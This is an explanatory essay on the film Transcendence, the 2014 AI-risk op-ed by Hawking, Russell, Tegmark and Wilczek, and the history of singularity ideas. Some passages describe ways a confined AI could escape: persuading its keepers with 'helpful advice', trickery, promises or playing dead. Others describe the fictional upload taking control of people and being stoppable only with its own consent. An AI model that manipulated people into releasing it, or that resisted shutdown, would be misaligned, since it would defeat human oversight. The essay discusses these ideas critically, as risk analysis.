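# The film Transcendence and the 2014 op-ed by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

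## What did people mean by the singularity, and who was warning about AI, before April 2014?

*Transcendence* is an American science-fiction thriller that Warner Bros. released in April 2014. It follows a dying AI researcher whose wife and friend copy his mind into a computer, where it grows far beyond human ability. On 19 April, during the film's opening weekend, the Huffington Post published "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", an op-ed prompted by the film. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever". The Independent, a British newspaper, ran a slightly different version on 1 May.

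By the time Transcendence came out, mathematicians, engineers and novelists had been arguing and warning about superhuman machines for half a century, often under the name "the singularity". The term covered three separate ideas, from three men who disagreed about what was coming and how much anyone could know about it.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument doesn't set a date or a speed, though he separately guessed that someone would probably build such a machine before the year 2000.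 People disagree about whether this repeated improvement would really lead to an explosion.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition covers most of what people now mean by AI risk, but when Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage at the head of a chapter section forty years later, he stopped just before it. Others had been blunter than Good. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

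Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made "singularity" the name for all this. His own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. He set out the idea in full ten years later, in a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, such as x = 0 for 1/x; in physics, it is the centre of a black hole, which no outside observer can see. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the word for a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Forecasting technology means forecasting what human minds will come up with, so forecasters have nothing to reason from once something smarter than people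 drives progress. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they kept finding that they could not imagine the future beyond the next few decades.

AI was one of his four routes to that point. In the other three, large computer networks might "wake up", people might join so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

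Vinge was also the most pessimistic of the three, and his talk is a better candidate for the founding document of AI risk than its title suggests. He complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge said, would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought human extinction was possible and that bans would fail because whoever broke them would gain too much in trade or war. He also doubted that confining the machine would work. A person shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly would, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Nor did he trust rules built into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, and competition would favour the dangerous one.

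Kurzweil, an American inventor, turned the singularity into an optimistic forecast with a date. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described it as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the idea that evolution, including that of technology, speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade and the power of information technology about every year. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

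Kurzweil based his date for the singularity, 2045, on a hardware calculation that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. He supposed that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year would then add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, roughly his figure for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, and a year's production would be a billion times the capacity of all those brains. He placed the singularity at that point. AI Impacts objects that he gave no clear reason why matching all of humanity every year would not be a profound disruption, but producing a billion times as much would be. Kurzweil granted that hardware is not enough without software, and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, on a similar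 exponential curve.

Kurzweil's forecast was hopeful because he expected people to merge with their machines, partly through microscopic robots in the brain, so that they would never face a rival species: "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". But he also wrote a chapter on the dangers, with a passage on defence against "unfriendly" AI. Newspaper readers would have seen a simpler version, as in the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. The book was a bestseller. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, records that Kurzweil co-founded a yearly Singularity Summit in 2006 and a Singularity University in 2008, and became a director of engineering at Google in 2012. By then the public probably knew the word "singularity" mainly through him.

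Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, separated the three ideas in an essay on the blog of MIRI (2007), the institute he had co-founded. He argued that the modest forms of these ideas support one another: technology accelerates, smarter minds would make the future much stranger, and intelligence can be used to improve itself. The strong forms, he said, contradict one another. For example, a prediction for 2099 based on today's curve of computing power contradicts Vinge, because it assumes we can know what superhuman minds will do, and Good, because progress should outpace the old curve once machines do the designing. Yudkowsky disliked seeing the ideas blended into "Singularity paste", and disliked even more a fourth, popular meaning, in which some crazy nerds await some huge unspecified nerd event. Any scientist who wanted colleagues to worry about AI had to overcome that reputation.

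### Superintelligence, uploading and existential risk

By 2014 "superintelligence" had largely replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Pueyo uses the term in its usual sense, for an artificial intelligence that vastly outperforms people in most or all dimensions of intelligence and so pursues almost any goal better than they can. Vinge had distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is like a human mind but runs faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which would be qualitatively better. Speed alone might never produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might still not reach one human insight.

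Mind uploading, which researchers usually call whole brain emulation, means copying a brain's structure into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person did. It is one conceivable route to superintelligence, because an uploaded mind on a fast enough computer would already be superhuman in Vinge's weak sense. Specialists at the time did not think it was the most likely route. Pueyo, following the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports the view that engineers would reach superintelligence more easily from first principles than by emulating brains. Although the film combines uploading with superintelligence, the op-ed's argument depends only on superintelligence.

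An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its long-term potential. A lasting worldwide tyranny could count even if billions of people were still alive, but a terrible war would not if civilisation recovered from it.

### AI in early 2014

The machines people admired at the time were far from any of this. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Apple had put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone that same year, and Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads in California. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek cited the same examples in their op-ed. These examples are now dated and don't show what AI can do in 2026.

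Most AI researchers did not treat superintelligence as part of their job. In 2008 the president of their main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel of leading figures to discuss the field's long-term future. According to Pueyo, its members seem to have taken eventual human-level AI for granted. They were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, though some wanted further research on it.

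A survey of experts in 2012 and 2013 by Vincent Müller and Bostrom found similar expectations about timing. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Müller and Bostrom found some of their respondents at conferences on general AI, which tend to attract believers, so these estimates may be too early. Even allowing for a large bias, many people in the field expected such machines within their own or their children's lifetimes, yet hardly anyone was paid to study what would happen next.

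### The four institutes

The op-ed's authors named four small non-profit institutes as the exceptions.

The oldest began in 2000, when Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, at first to build a "friendly" superhuman AI themselves. In December 2012 the institute passed its Singularity Summit to Singularity University and agreed to rename itself so that nobody would confuse the two brands. It has been the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013. Researchers influenced the choice of name, because, as MIRI (2013) told its supporters, they had said they could feel awkward working under one that sounded narrow or "partisan". The stated mission, to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, stayed the same.

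Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about civilisation's prospects. AI was not its main focus at first. In his insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that in its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director and did a good deal of work on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. An early manuscript was circulating at a conference in Oxford by January 2011. The institute hired its first technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Oxford closed it in April 2024.

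The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet-calling company Skype, launched the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012. They wanted academics to study threats to the human species that come from human activity, including AI. Rees had published a book on such threats, *Our Final Hour*, in 2003. According to the 2013 post *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, the centre had neither premises nor long-term funding when it launched.

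Tegmark and four others, including Tallinn, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Pueyo dates its creation to May, but it must have existed at least in name by April, because the op-ed lists it.

### The four authors

Only Russell worked in AI. He was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and, with Peter Norvig, had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard university textbook. Hawking, a Cambridge cosmologist known for his work on black holes and for *A Brief History of Time*, was probably the most famous living scientist. Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had just published a popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe*. Wilczek, also at MIT, had shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the force that binds quarks together.

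Three of the four already had ties to the institutes they were recommending. The University of Cambridge (2014), announcing the op-ed on its philosophy pages on 6 May, described Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as members of CSER's advisory board. Tegmark had advised the project before the centre existed; The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* lists him and Bostrom among its external advisers. He and Bostrom had also written a 2005 paper in *Nature* on how to put an upper limit on the chance of a planet-destroying catastrophe, given that no one would survive to record one. Russell had given the keynote address at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Sandberg's institute hosted in Oxford in September 2013. The Cambridge notice describes Wilczek only as a Nobel laureate.

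These ties were open, and there was nothing improper about them. But at least three of the op-ed's four writers already belonged to the small circle that had been worrying about AI for years, so the op-ed was not the work of four outsiders alarmed by a film.

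## What happens in Transcendence, and how much of it could happen?

### The plot

Will Caster (Johnny Depp) is a Californian AI researcher who is developing a supercomputer called the Physically Independent Neural Network (PINN) with his wife, Evelyn (Rebecca Hall). At a TED-style conference, he says he wants to build an AI with more brainpower than everyone who has ever lived combined. A man in the audience asks whether he is trying to create a god. Will answers, "Isn't that what man has always done?" (Corliss, 2014, *Transcendence Has Only Artificial Intelligence*, *Time*). The man then shoots him with a bullet carrying polonium, a radioactive poison, which leaves Will a month to live at most. The shooter belongs to an underground group called Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT), whose members attack AI laboratories around the country at the same time.

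One of the researchers RIFT killed had recently copied a monkey's mind into a computer. Evelyn decides to do the same for Will. She steals PINN's quantum processors and sets up a laboratory in an abandoned building with Max Waters (Paul Bettany), the couple's closest friend. They attach electrodes to Will's head and record his brain while he reads out the words in the Oxford English Dictionary. Will dies and the upload seems to have failed. They are about to give up when a message appears on the screen asking whether anyone is there.

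The uploaded Will immediately starts rewriting his own code and asks to be connected to the internet. Max doesn't believe the machine is Will and wants to switch it off, so Evelyn throws him out. RIFT kidnaps Max and uses his phone to trace Evelyn, but she connects Will by satellite just before the group arrives. Overnight he makes millions on the stock market, and Evelyn uses the money to buy up Brightwood, a failing desert town, where they spend two years building a solar-powered underground laboratory.

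At Brightwood, Will makes breakthroughs in energy, medicine and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. His nanoparticles can repair almost anything, including people. Sick people flock to the town, and a man blind from birth gains his sight. But the particles also stay in the patients and connect them to Will, who can take over their bodies and speak through them. Evelyn is horrified when he speaks to her through a construction boss she hired. She also finds that he is monitoring her body closely enough to know when she is afraid of him. When the couple's old mentor, Joseph Tagger (Morgan Freeman), and an FBI agent visit, they decide that Will is raising an army. The government allies with RIFT, and eventually Evelyn joins them. By then wind and rain are carrying the particles around the world, and they have begun to clear up pollution and disease.

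Max and RIFT write a computer virus to delete Will's code. Because Will has spread through every networked computer, the virus will also bring down the networks, and most of modern life with them. Evelyn carries it in her body, expecting Will to upload her. He meets her in a new body he has grown and knows at once what she has come to do. Outside, soldiers and RIFT shell the site, cut off much of its power and fatally wound Evelyn. RIFT's leader, Bree (Kate Mara), threatens to kill Max unless Will uploads the virus. Will has enough power left to heal Evelyn or upload the virus, but not both. Evelyn tells him that Max should not die for what she and Will did. Will uploads the virus, he and Evelyn die together, and the power goes out worldwide.

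The last scene takes place three years later in the Casters' garden in Berkeley, in a world without the internet. Will had enclosed the garden in a Faraday cage, a metal mesh that keeps out radio signals. Max sees a drop of water fall from a sunflower into an oily puddle and clean it instantly, showing that some of the particles have survived.

RIFT brings about nearly everything it wants to prevent. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, notes in *Film Review* (2014) that nobody would have uploaded Will if RIFT had not shot him, and that Evelyn would not have hurried him onto the internet if RIFT had not raided the laboratory. Later, hoping to disgust the public, RIFT posts a video of a man whom Will has made strong enough to lift 800 pounds, but new volunteers turn up asking for the same treatment. Baum thinks professional police would probably have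 done better each time if they had taken the danger seriously.

### The making of the film and its use of "the singularity"

Jack Paglen wrote the script without a commission, and in 2012 it appeared on the Black List, an annual survey of the film industry's favourite unproduced screenplays. Wally Pfister, who had won an Oscar as Christopher Nolan's cinematographer, directed the film, his first. Nolan was an executive producer. Pfister wrote eight more drafts without credit and shot the film over 62 days in 2013. Elon Musk, who soon became one of the best-known people warning about AI, appears as himself in the conference audience.

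Pfister took more advice than most directors do. He visited professors at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and hired two from Berkeley: Jose Carmena, who works on connecting brains to machines, and Michel Maharbiz, who specializes in very small devices. They spent ten hours with Pfister going through the script line by line, according to Zeitchik's Los Angeles Times feature, *Transcendence raises concerns of the digital age*. Paglen told Zeitchik that he wanted "contemporary science fiction, with as few leaps as possible", which is why the film looks like the present day.

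Early in the film, Caster uses the word "singularity" in his conference speech, then says he prefers "transcendence". In *The Colossus of Northern California*, a review for the science-fiction magazine *Locus*, Westfahl (2014) suspects that he says this for viewers who would otherwise not understand the title. Warner Bros. named the second cinema trailer "Singularity", and it won an industry award for its title graphics. In one trailer, Caster talks about "the path to building superintelligence". OUPblog's *The viability of Transcendence* used that phrase to introduce a set of videos by Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Oxford University Press was about to publish.

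The singularity in the film is mostly Ray Kurzweil's. VICE's *The Pop Singularity of ‘Transcendence’* calls it perhaps the first science-fiction film to show the idea as the public then understood it, with a hero who, like Kurzweil, refuses to accept death and uses AI and nanotechnology to escape it. The self-rewriting code comes from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge's idea, that nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind would do, is the hardest to film. Westfahl argues that Paglen failed to portray such a mind, as every science-fiction writer must. He points out that very few people devote their lives to improving or oppressing animals, so a being far above us would probably spend most of its time on things we couldn't follow. But audiences want stories about people, so Will cures the sick and worries about his marriage. The film, which was shown in 3,455 cinemas, mixes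 these ideas about the singularity in a way Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained about seven years earlier, when he called the result "Singularity paste".

### Box office and reviews

The film lost money. TheWrap's *‘Transcendence’ Tanks for Johnny Depp’s 4th Box-Office Flop in Row* put its budget at $100 million, and Contactmusic's *Johnny Depp's 'Transcendence' Bombs On Opening Weekend* put it at "an apparent $150 million". It opened in fourth place in North America, taking $10.9 million that weekend. It made $23 million there in total and $80 million elsewhere, including about $20 million in China. Because cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales, the combined $103 million was not enough to recover even the lower budget figure. The trade site Deadline thought the loss could reach $100 million, but that about $35 million was more realistic.

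On Rotten Tomatoes, 19% of 228 critics reviewed the film favourably. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gives it 42 out of 100. Audiences leaving the cinema also rated it poorly, with a C+.

Corliss's review is typical of the hostile ones. He found the film "provocative but ponderous", full of good ideas that were lost as it built toward an action climax that never came. He thought Depp was so subdued that he hardly seemed to be acting. Kenneth Turan of the Los Angeles Times liked the film much better. In *‘Transcendence’ rises above the sci-fi genre*, he found the ideas at least as involving as the images, and he praised Paglen and Pfister for refusing to reduce those ideas to good against evil.

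The reviewers who cared most about the film's ideas disagreed about which side it was on. MaryAnn Johanson, in FlickFilosopher's *Transcendence review*, called it "anti-science crap", a sermon against building AI in which the terrorists turn out to be right. Giulio Prisco is an advocate of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. In *"Transcendence" A Movie Review*, Prisco (2014) guessed that most viewers would end up believing that the upload really was Will and that he meant well. He blamed the bad reviews on critics who disliked that conclusion, but he offered no evidence, and the complaints about plot and pacing are a simpler explanation. Westfahl kept rooting for Will after every character had turned against him. The script itself is ambiguous, and Baum's argument about whether Will should have been destroyed depends on that ambiguity.

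### Copying a brain

Pfister knew that the film's central event was impossible. "Obviously you can't upload a human mind into a machine," he told the Georgia State Signal, a student newspaper. Two scientists assessed how far away mind uploading was in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), broadcast on American public radio on 9 May 2014. They were Stuart Russell, by then a co-author of the op-ed, and Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. Both thought the film raised a real problem, though its science was absurd.

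Russell found the upload "the most difficult part to swallow", according to The World's write-up of the interviews. In the film, the researchers attach perhaps 25 electrodes to Will's scalp and drill a little way into his brain. Koch said that people store memories in synapses, the contact points between nerve cells, and that a human brain has about a quadrillion of them, or about 40 trillion for each electrode. No one knew how much detail a copy would need, either. If it had to include the molecules inside each synapse, Koch said, science was "almost infinitely far removed from that practical possibility".

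More electrodes wouldn't solve the problem, because electrodes record the brain's electrical activity and Evelyn needs its structure. Even a perfect recording of Will reading the dictionary would show how his brain responds to those words but miss whatever he wasn't thinking about, which is most of what he knows. Mark Gubrud, a determined opponent of transhumanism who reviewed the film for the blog Futurisms, compared the method to reading a phone book with the naked eye from a thousand miles away. He accepted that uploading might be physically possible but thought it would almost certainly require dissecting the brain.

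The film's advisers largely agreed. In an interview with Sloan Science and Film, Carmena explained that a realistic version would have had to open Will's skull. The film couldn't show this because of its rating for younger audiences, so it used electrodes as a compromise. Carmena's laboratory could already record from neurons and use machine learning to translate their activity into an intention, such as moving an arm or a cursor. He saw a huge leap from there to uploading someone's experience, and wasn't sure that anyone could ever do it. Maharbiz had helped write a paper on whether scientists could record every neuron in a mouse's brain at once, which they were a long way from being able to do.

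Maharbiz was also amused by the escape to the satellite, which seems to take 32 seconds. "And I can't download a YouTube clip in thirty-two seconds," he said. Even if each of Koch's quadrillion synapses needed only one byte, which is probably far too few, Will would take up a million gigabytes, and sending him in 32 seconds would require a link carrying 250 trillion bits per second.

Having a map of a brain doesn't mean being able to simulate it, either. Koch's example was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons, which scientists still couldn't simulate accurately in 2014. Biologists had published its complete wiring diagram in 1986.

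Brain mapping has advanced considerably since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published in *Nature* the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple working model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The model correctly predicted which neurons would make a fly put out its mouthparts at the taste of sugar. In April 2025 another consortium, MICrONS, published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. It had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. The researchers had to cut the tissue into tens of thousands of slices to map it, much as Gubrud supposed. By Koch's figure, a human brain has about two million times as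 many synapses as that cubic millimetre.

Emulation, which means making the copy behave like the original, has progressed much more slowly. Shiu's fly model leaves out hormones, most of the differences between neurons, and learning. Even the worm is still difficult to emulate. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated its neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The signals often didn't go where the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also signal through chemicals that they release outside the synapses. So a map of the connections isn't enough to predict what even this small brain will do. In the film, Evelyn starts from a working monkey upload, which is far beyond anything in these papers. Prisco, who wanted uploading to happen, put it decades away in 2014 and complained that the film's present-day setting might make people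 expect it next week.

### The person in the machine

Even if the copying worked, Evelyn would still have to ask whether the result was conscious and whether it was her husband. The script handles consciousness as a joke. Tagger asks PINN, and later Will, to prove that it is self-aware, and each replies by asking whether Tagger can prove that he is. Koch thought this was fair, since nobody can check another person's consciousness directly and we rely on what people tell us. He expected programmers to be able to build machines that behave as if they have feelings and say that they do, but he said nobody could tell whether the feelings were real without an agreed theory of consciousness. Russell said that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back, because "we really have absolutely no idea what consciousness is".

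Gubrud thinks the script uses a trick of timing to avoid the question of whether the upload is really Will. The upload wakes up just after Will dies, so the audience sees one continuous life. If it had woken a day earlier, while Will was still alive, it would have been obvious that Evelyn had made a copy. Gubrud calls her belief that the software is Will a fallacy. Some philosophers would disagree, saying that survival requires only a good enough copy, but Gubrud is right that the timing hides the question.

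### Runaway intelligence, nanoparticles and the virus

Russell found what happens after the upload much more plausible. Once a machine is intelligent enough to improve its own software and hardware, he told Science Friday, "there's no limit to how smart it can become". He had written much the same in the Huffington Post on 29 April, calling some of the film's technical details "a non-starter" but superhuman AI quite possible. The op-ed briefly drew the same distinction, saying that a real transition might play out differently from the film's. Not everyone in AI agreed. In a review titled *Transcendence*, Miller, another AI researcher, described the field as "(at best) decades away from being ethically interesting".

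The escape from the laboratory is close to what people who worried about AI had described. A machine cut off from the internet needs a person to connect it, and VICE lists ways it might get someone to do so, such as trickery, promises, or playing dead until someone plugs it in to find out what is wrong. Vinge made the same point in 1993 with his example of a prisoner who gives "helpful advice". In the film, Will's widow controls the connection, and he hardly has to persuade her.

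The quantum processors are mostly unnecessary to the film's premise. Gubrud objects that quantum computing had nothing to do with AI, and points out that the stolen processors stop mattering once Will can run on ordinary computers across the internet.

The nanoparticles are even less plausible. They repair smashed solar panels and heal gunshot wounds in seconds. Barney Pell, an AI expert writing for the technology site Recode in May 2014, said that such self-organising particles "could quite possibly violate laws of physics". Maharbiz, who had advised on them, said that they "violate tons of laws of thermodynamics" and gave the solar panels as his example. Rearranging matter in seconds means delivering all the energy it takes in seconds, and much of that energy turns into heat. Gubrud argues that particles healing a wound at the speed shown would cook the flesh around it. He adds that if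 flesh could repair itself that fast, it would probably have evolved to do so already. Miniature machines that assemble things molecule by molecule are nonetheless an old and serious proposal, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s.

The ending is also hard to believe. Max and RIFT base their virus on Will's "source code", but Will began rewriting that code as soon as he woke up. VICE points out that little of it should have been left to attack after two years. Johanson asks why a mind cleverer than all of humanity can't deal with a virus in a nanosecond. One answer is that Will sees what Evelyn is carrying as soon as she arrives, and chooses to take it in to save his friend's life. Baum's analysis starts from that choice.

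### Should they have destroyed him?

Baum published his review in September 2014 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He treats the film as a set of practical problems about dangerous technology. One is who should develop AI, where he discusses the Casters' refusal of government money alongside a survey he had helped run. The AI experts surveyed tended to think that harmful AI was more likely to come from the US military or an open-source project than from a private company, but they were split over which of the first two was worse.

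Baum calls the uploaded Will "a fairly soft takeoff". Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff happens very fast, perhaps in hours or days, while a soft one leaves people time to respond. Baum's reason is that Will is weaker than the AIs many writers on the subject think possible. That reason concerns power, whereas takeoff is about speed, but the film supports him on speed too. Will soon becomes brilliant, but he needs two years, a town, a construction crew and a field of solar panels before he can threaten anyone, and his enemies know roughly where he is during that time.

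Even so, Evelyn, Max, the FBI and the army, who all agree in the end that Will must be stopped, succeed only because he accepts the virus. Baum writes that Will is "in complete control of the outcome". If people can't reverse a soft takeoff without the machine's consent, they have even less chance with a hard one, so the decision to switch the machine on matters most. Evelyn made that decision in a hurry, while her husband was dying. Baum expects real developers to face other pressures, such as a rival about to launch first, or a disaster like climate change that makes a gamble on AI look worthwhile. He concludes that "society must get it right the first time, every time", because a failure could be worldwide and permanent.

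Then he asks whether the characters were right to destroy Will, and concludes that it depends on what happens to the internet. He reasons that people need the internet and other electronics to build a good AI or settle space. Without them, humanity can last at most about a billion years on Earth, but by spreading into space it could last many times longer. In his view, Will was already moving in that direction and appears to be conscious and happy. Will had also made people healthier and cleaned up their surroundings, so he would more likely than not have gone on doing good.

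If the electronics are gone for good, Baum says, destroying Will was wrong. Letting him live is better if *p* × *G* is greater than *E*, where *G* is the value of a long future in space, *p* is the chance that Will would bring it about, and *E* is the value of humanity's remaining time on Earth without electronics. If *G* is only a thousand times *E*, which is modest by Baum's reckoning, even a 1% chance of that future is worth ten times as much as the certainty of a billion years on Earth without electronics.

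Baum says destroying Will was right if the electronics come back, because humanity can then still reach *G* without him, with some probability *q*. Baum thinks *q* is higher than *p*, since people who had lived through Will could picture the danger vividly and would think harder before launching another AI. A delay of a few decades hardly matters when the future at stake is so long.

Baum's argument depends almost entirely on *G* being enormous. That requires a moral view in which the value of the future grows with the number of good lives in it, and lives in the remote future count as much as present ones. Someone who mainly cares about the people alive in the film would weigh free health care against a worldwide blackout and might not consider space at all. The argument does not require Will to be conscious. His own happiness would add some value, but the total is about the same as long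 as he protects other conscious beings.

The weakest premise is that Will would probably have continued to do good. "More likely than not" isn't enough, because a 60% chance of a wonderful future doesn't justify a 40% chance of one twice as bad as the first is good, and a mind able to fill space with good things could presumably fill it with bad ones. Baum doesn't subtract the chance of a terrible outcome multiplied by how terrible it would be. Will's good record is also poor evidence, since a tyrant with his powers would have spent those two years in much the same way. Healing people is how he gains control of them. Westfahl notes that the machines that cure his patients also implant the means to direct them. Baum's seven considerations don't mention that Will can take over the people he has healed, and a permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. Earlier in the same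 review, Baum writes that events vindicate RIFT because Will "becomes highly undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with his later verdict.

The best evidence in Will's favour is that he lets himself be destroyed when he could have saved Evelyn instead, which a power-hungry machine would not have done. The other characters learn this only after he is dead, too late to act on it.

The characters also don't know which of Baum's two cases they are in. The virus destroys software and shuts down the power grid, but engineers still know how to build computers, so a permanent loss seems much less likely than a long and miserable interruption. If so, Baum's reasoning supports what the characters did. Three years later, though, the power is still off, and only Max knows that working nanoparticles survive in the garden.

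## How did the op-ed come to be written?

On 13 January 2014, three months before *Transcendence* opened, Max Tegmark published an article in the Huffington Post called "Humanity in jeopardy". It already contained the core of the op-ed's long-term argument, much of it in nearly the same words. When the op-ed came out, TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* said it was "certain the movie got him thinking". The film may have got Hawking thinking, but it can't have inspired an argument that Tegmark, his co-author, had published in January.

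Tegmark had written most of the argument before January, for Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one question a year. The 2013 question was what people should be worried about, and Tegmark answered with an essay called *Life As We Know It*. He reused the essay in January 2014, and large parts of it appeared again that April in the op-ed, under four names.

### What Tegmark had already written

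All three pieces argue that superhuman machines are possible because there is "no physical law precluding particles from being" arranged into better computers than brains. They credit "Irving Good" with realising in 1965 that such machines could design still better ones, and Vernor Vinge with naming the result a singularity. They list the same feats: outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and out-manipulating leaders. They also call the arrival of such machines possibly the best or worst thing ever to happen. The name "Irving" is another clue, because Good published as I. J. Good, his friends called him Jack, and Russell's slides from the period have "I. J. Good".

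The op-ed is more cautious than Tegmark's 2013 essay. He wrote that if superhuman AI came, its effects "will be explosive", whereas the op-ed calls an explosive transition "possible". Where he wrote that machines could "rapidly" design better ones, the op-ed uses "repeatedly", which doesn't specify a speed. In the essay, whoever controlled the technology would outsmart all financial markets and out-manipulate all human leaders. The op-ed drops the "all" and begins the list with "One can imagine". It also adds weapons "we cannot even understand" to the list.

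The revision cut Vinge's contribution the most. Tegmark's essay had explained Vinge's point that nobody can make reliable predictions beyond the singularity. The op-ed keeps his term "singularity" but omits this point, so a reader would take the term to be another name for Good's intelligence explosion.

The word "singularity" nearly disappeared too. It appears three times in the body of the January article and in two headings, but only once in the op-ed, in quotation marks, next to the film's word "transcendence". The January article cites Ray Kurzweil and his date of 2045, while the op-ed mentions neither Kurzweil nor any date. (In the 2013 essay Tegmark had given Kurzweil's date as 2030, which is closer to Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI.) The op-ed calls its subject AI, using the term six times in about 525 words. "Superintelligent" appears only in the Huffington Post's headline,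 not in The Independent's version. "Risk" or "risks", which Tegmark did not use in the 2013 essay, appears four times in the op-ed, once as part of an institute's name.

These counts are tiny and come from short texts, and writers who wanted to bring in the film's word had another reason to use "singularity" less. But the question also changed. In 2013 Tegmark asked whether there would be a singularity in our lifetime and whether people should work for or against it. The question in the op-ed is how to get the benefits of AI and avoid the risks.

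The op-ed also leaves out much of what interested Tegmark about the subject. The 2013 essay discusses whether the machines would be conscious (he thought they probably would), whether they would fear death if they kept backups of themselves, and whether their descendants might bring much of the universe to life. It warns that a merger between people and machines could feel like "a hostile corporate takeover". It also proposes a level of spending, which the op-ed does not. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, the essay argues, it would be reasonable to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying it, which would have been about $800 billion a year worldwide.

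The op-ed has several things that Tegmark's pieces lack. It covers autonomous weapons as a near-term risk and economic upheaval as a medium-term one. It compares humanity's attitude to AI with a casual reply to a message from approaching aliens, and it lists the four institutes. It also says, in its best-known contrast, that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". Tegmark had come close to that in 2013 with the phrase "whoever or whatever controls this technology". Most of the other additions can be traced to Russell.

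### Russell's route

Russell had been asking what would happen if AI succeeded since at least 1995, when the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". Russell (2019) admits in *Human Compatible*, his book for general readers, that the section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. By 2010 many people had begun to think that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but most of them were outside the field. By 2013 Russell had decided that the question of AI's success was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

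In August of that year he put the question to his own profession at a panel he organised and chaired in Beijing, during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. His slides, *The Future of AI*, list reasons researchers might expect to succeed, among them accelerating progress and an "industrial and military AI race". The next slide quotes Good on the last invention people need ever make and adds that success "would be the biggest event in human history". Russell then showed the slide again with the added line "and perhaps the last event in human history". Eight months later, the op-ed made the same two statements in the same order.

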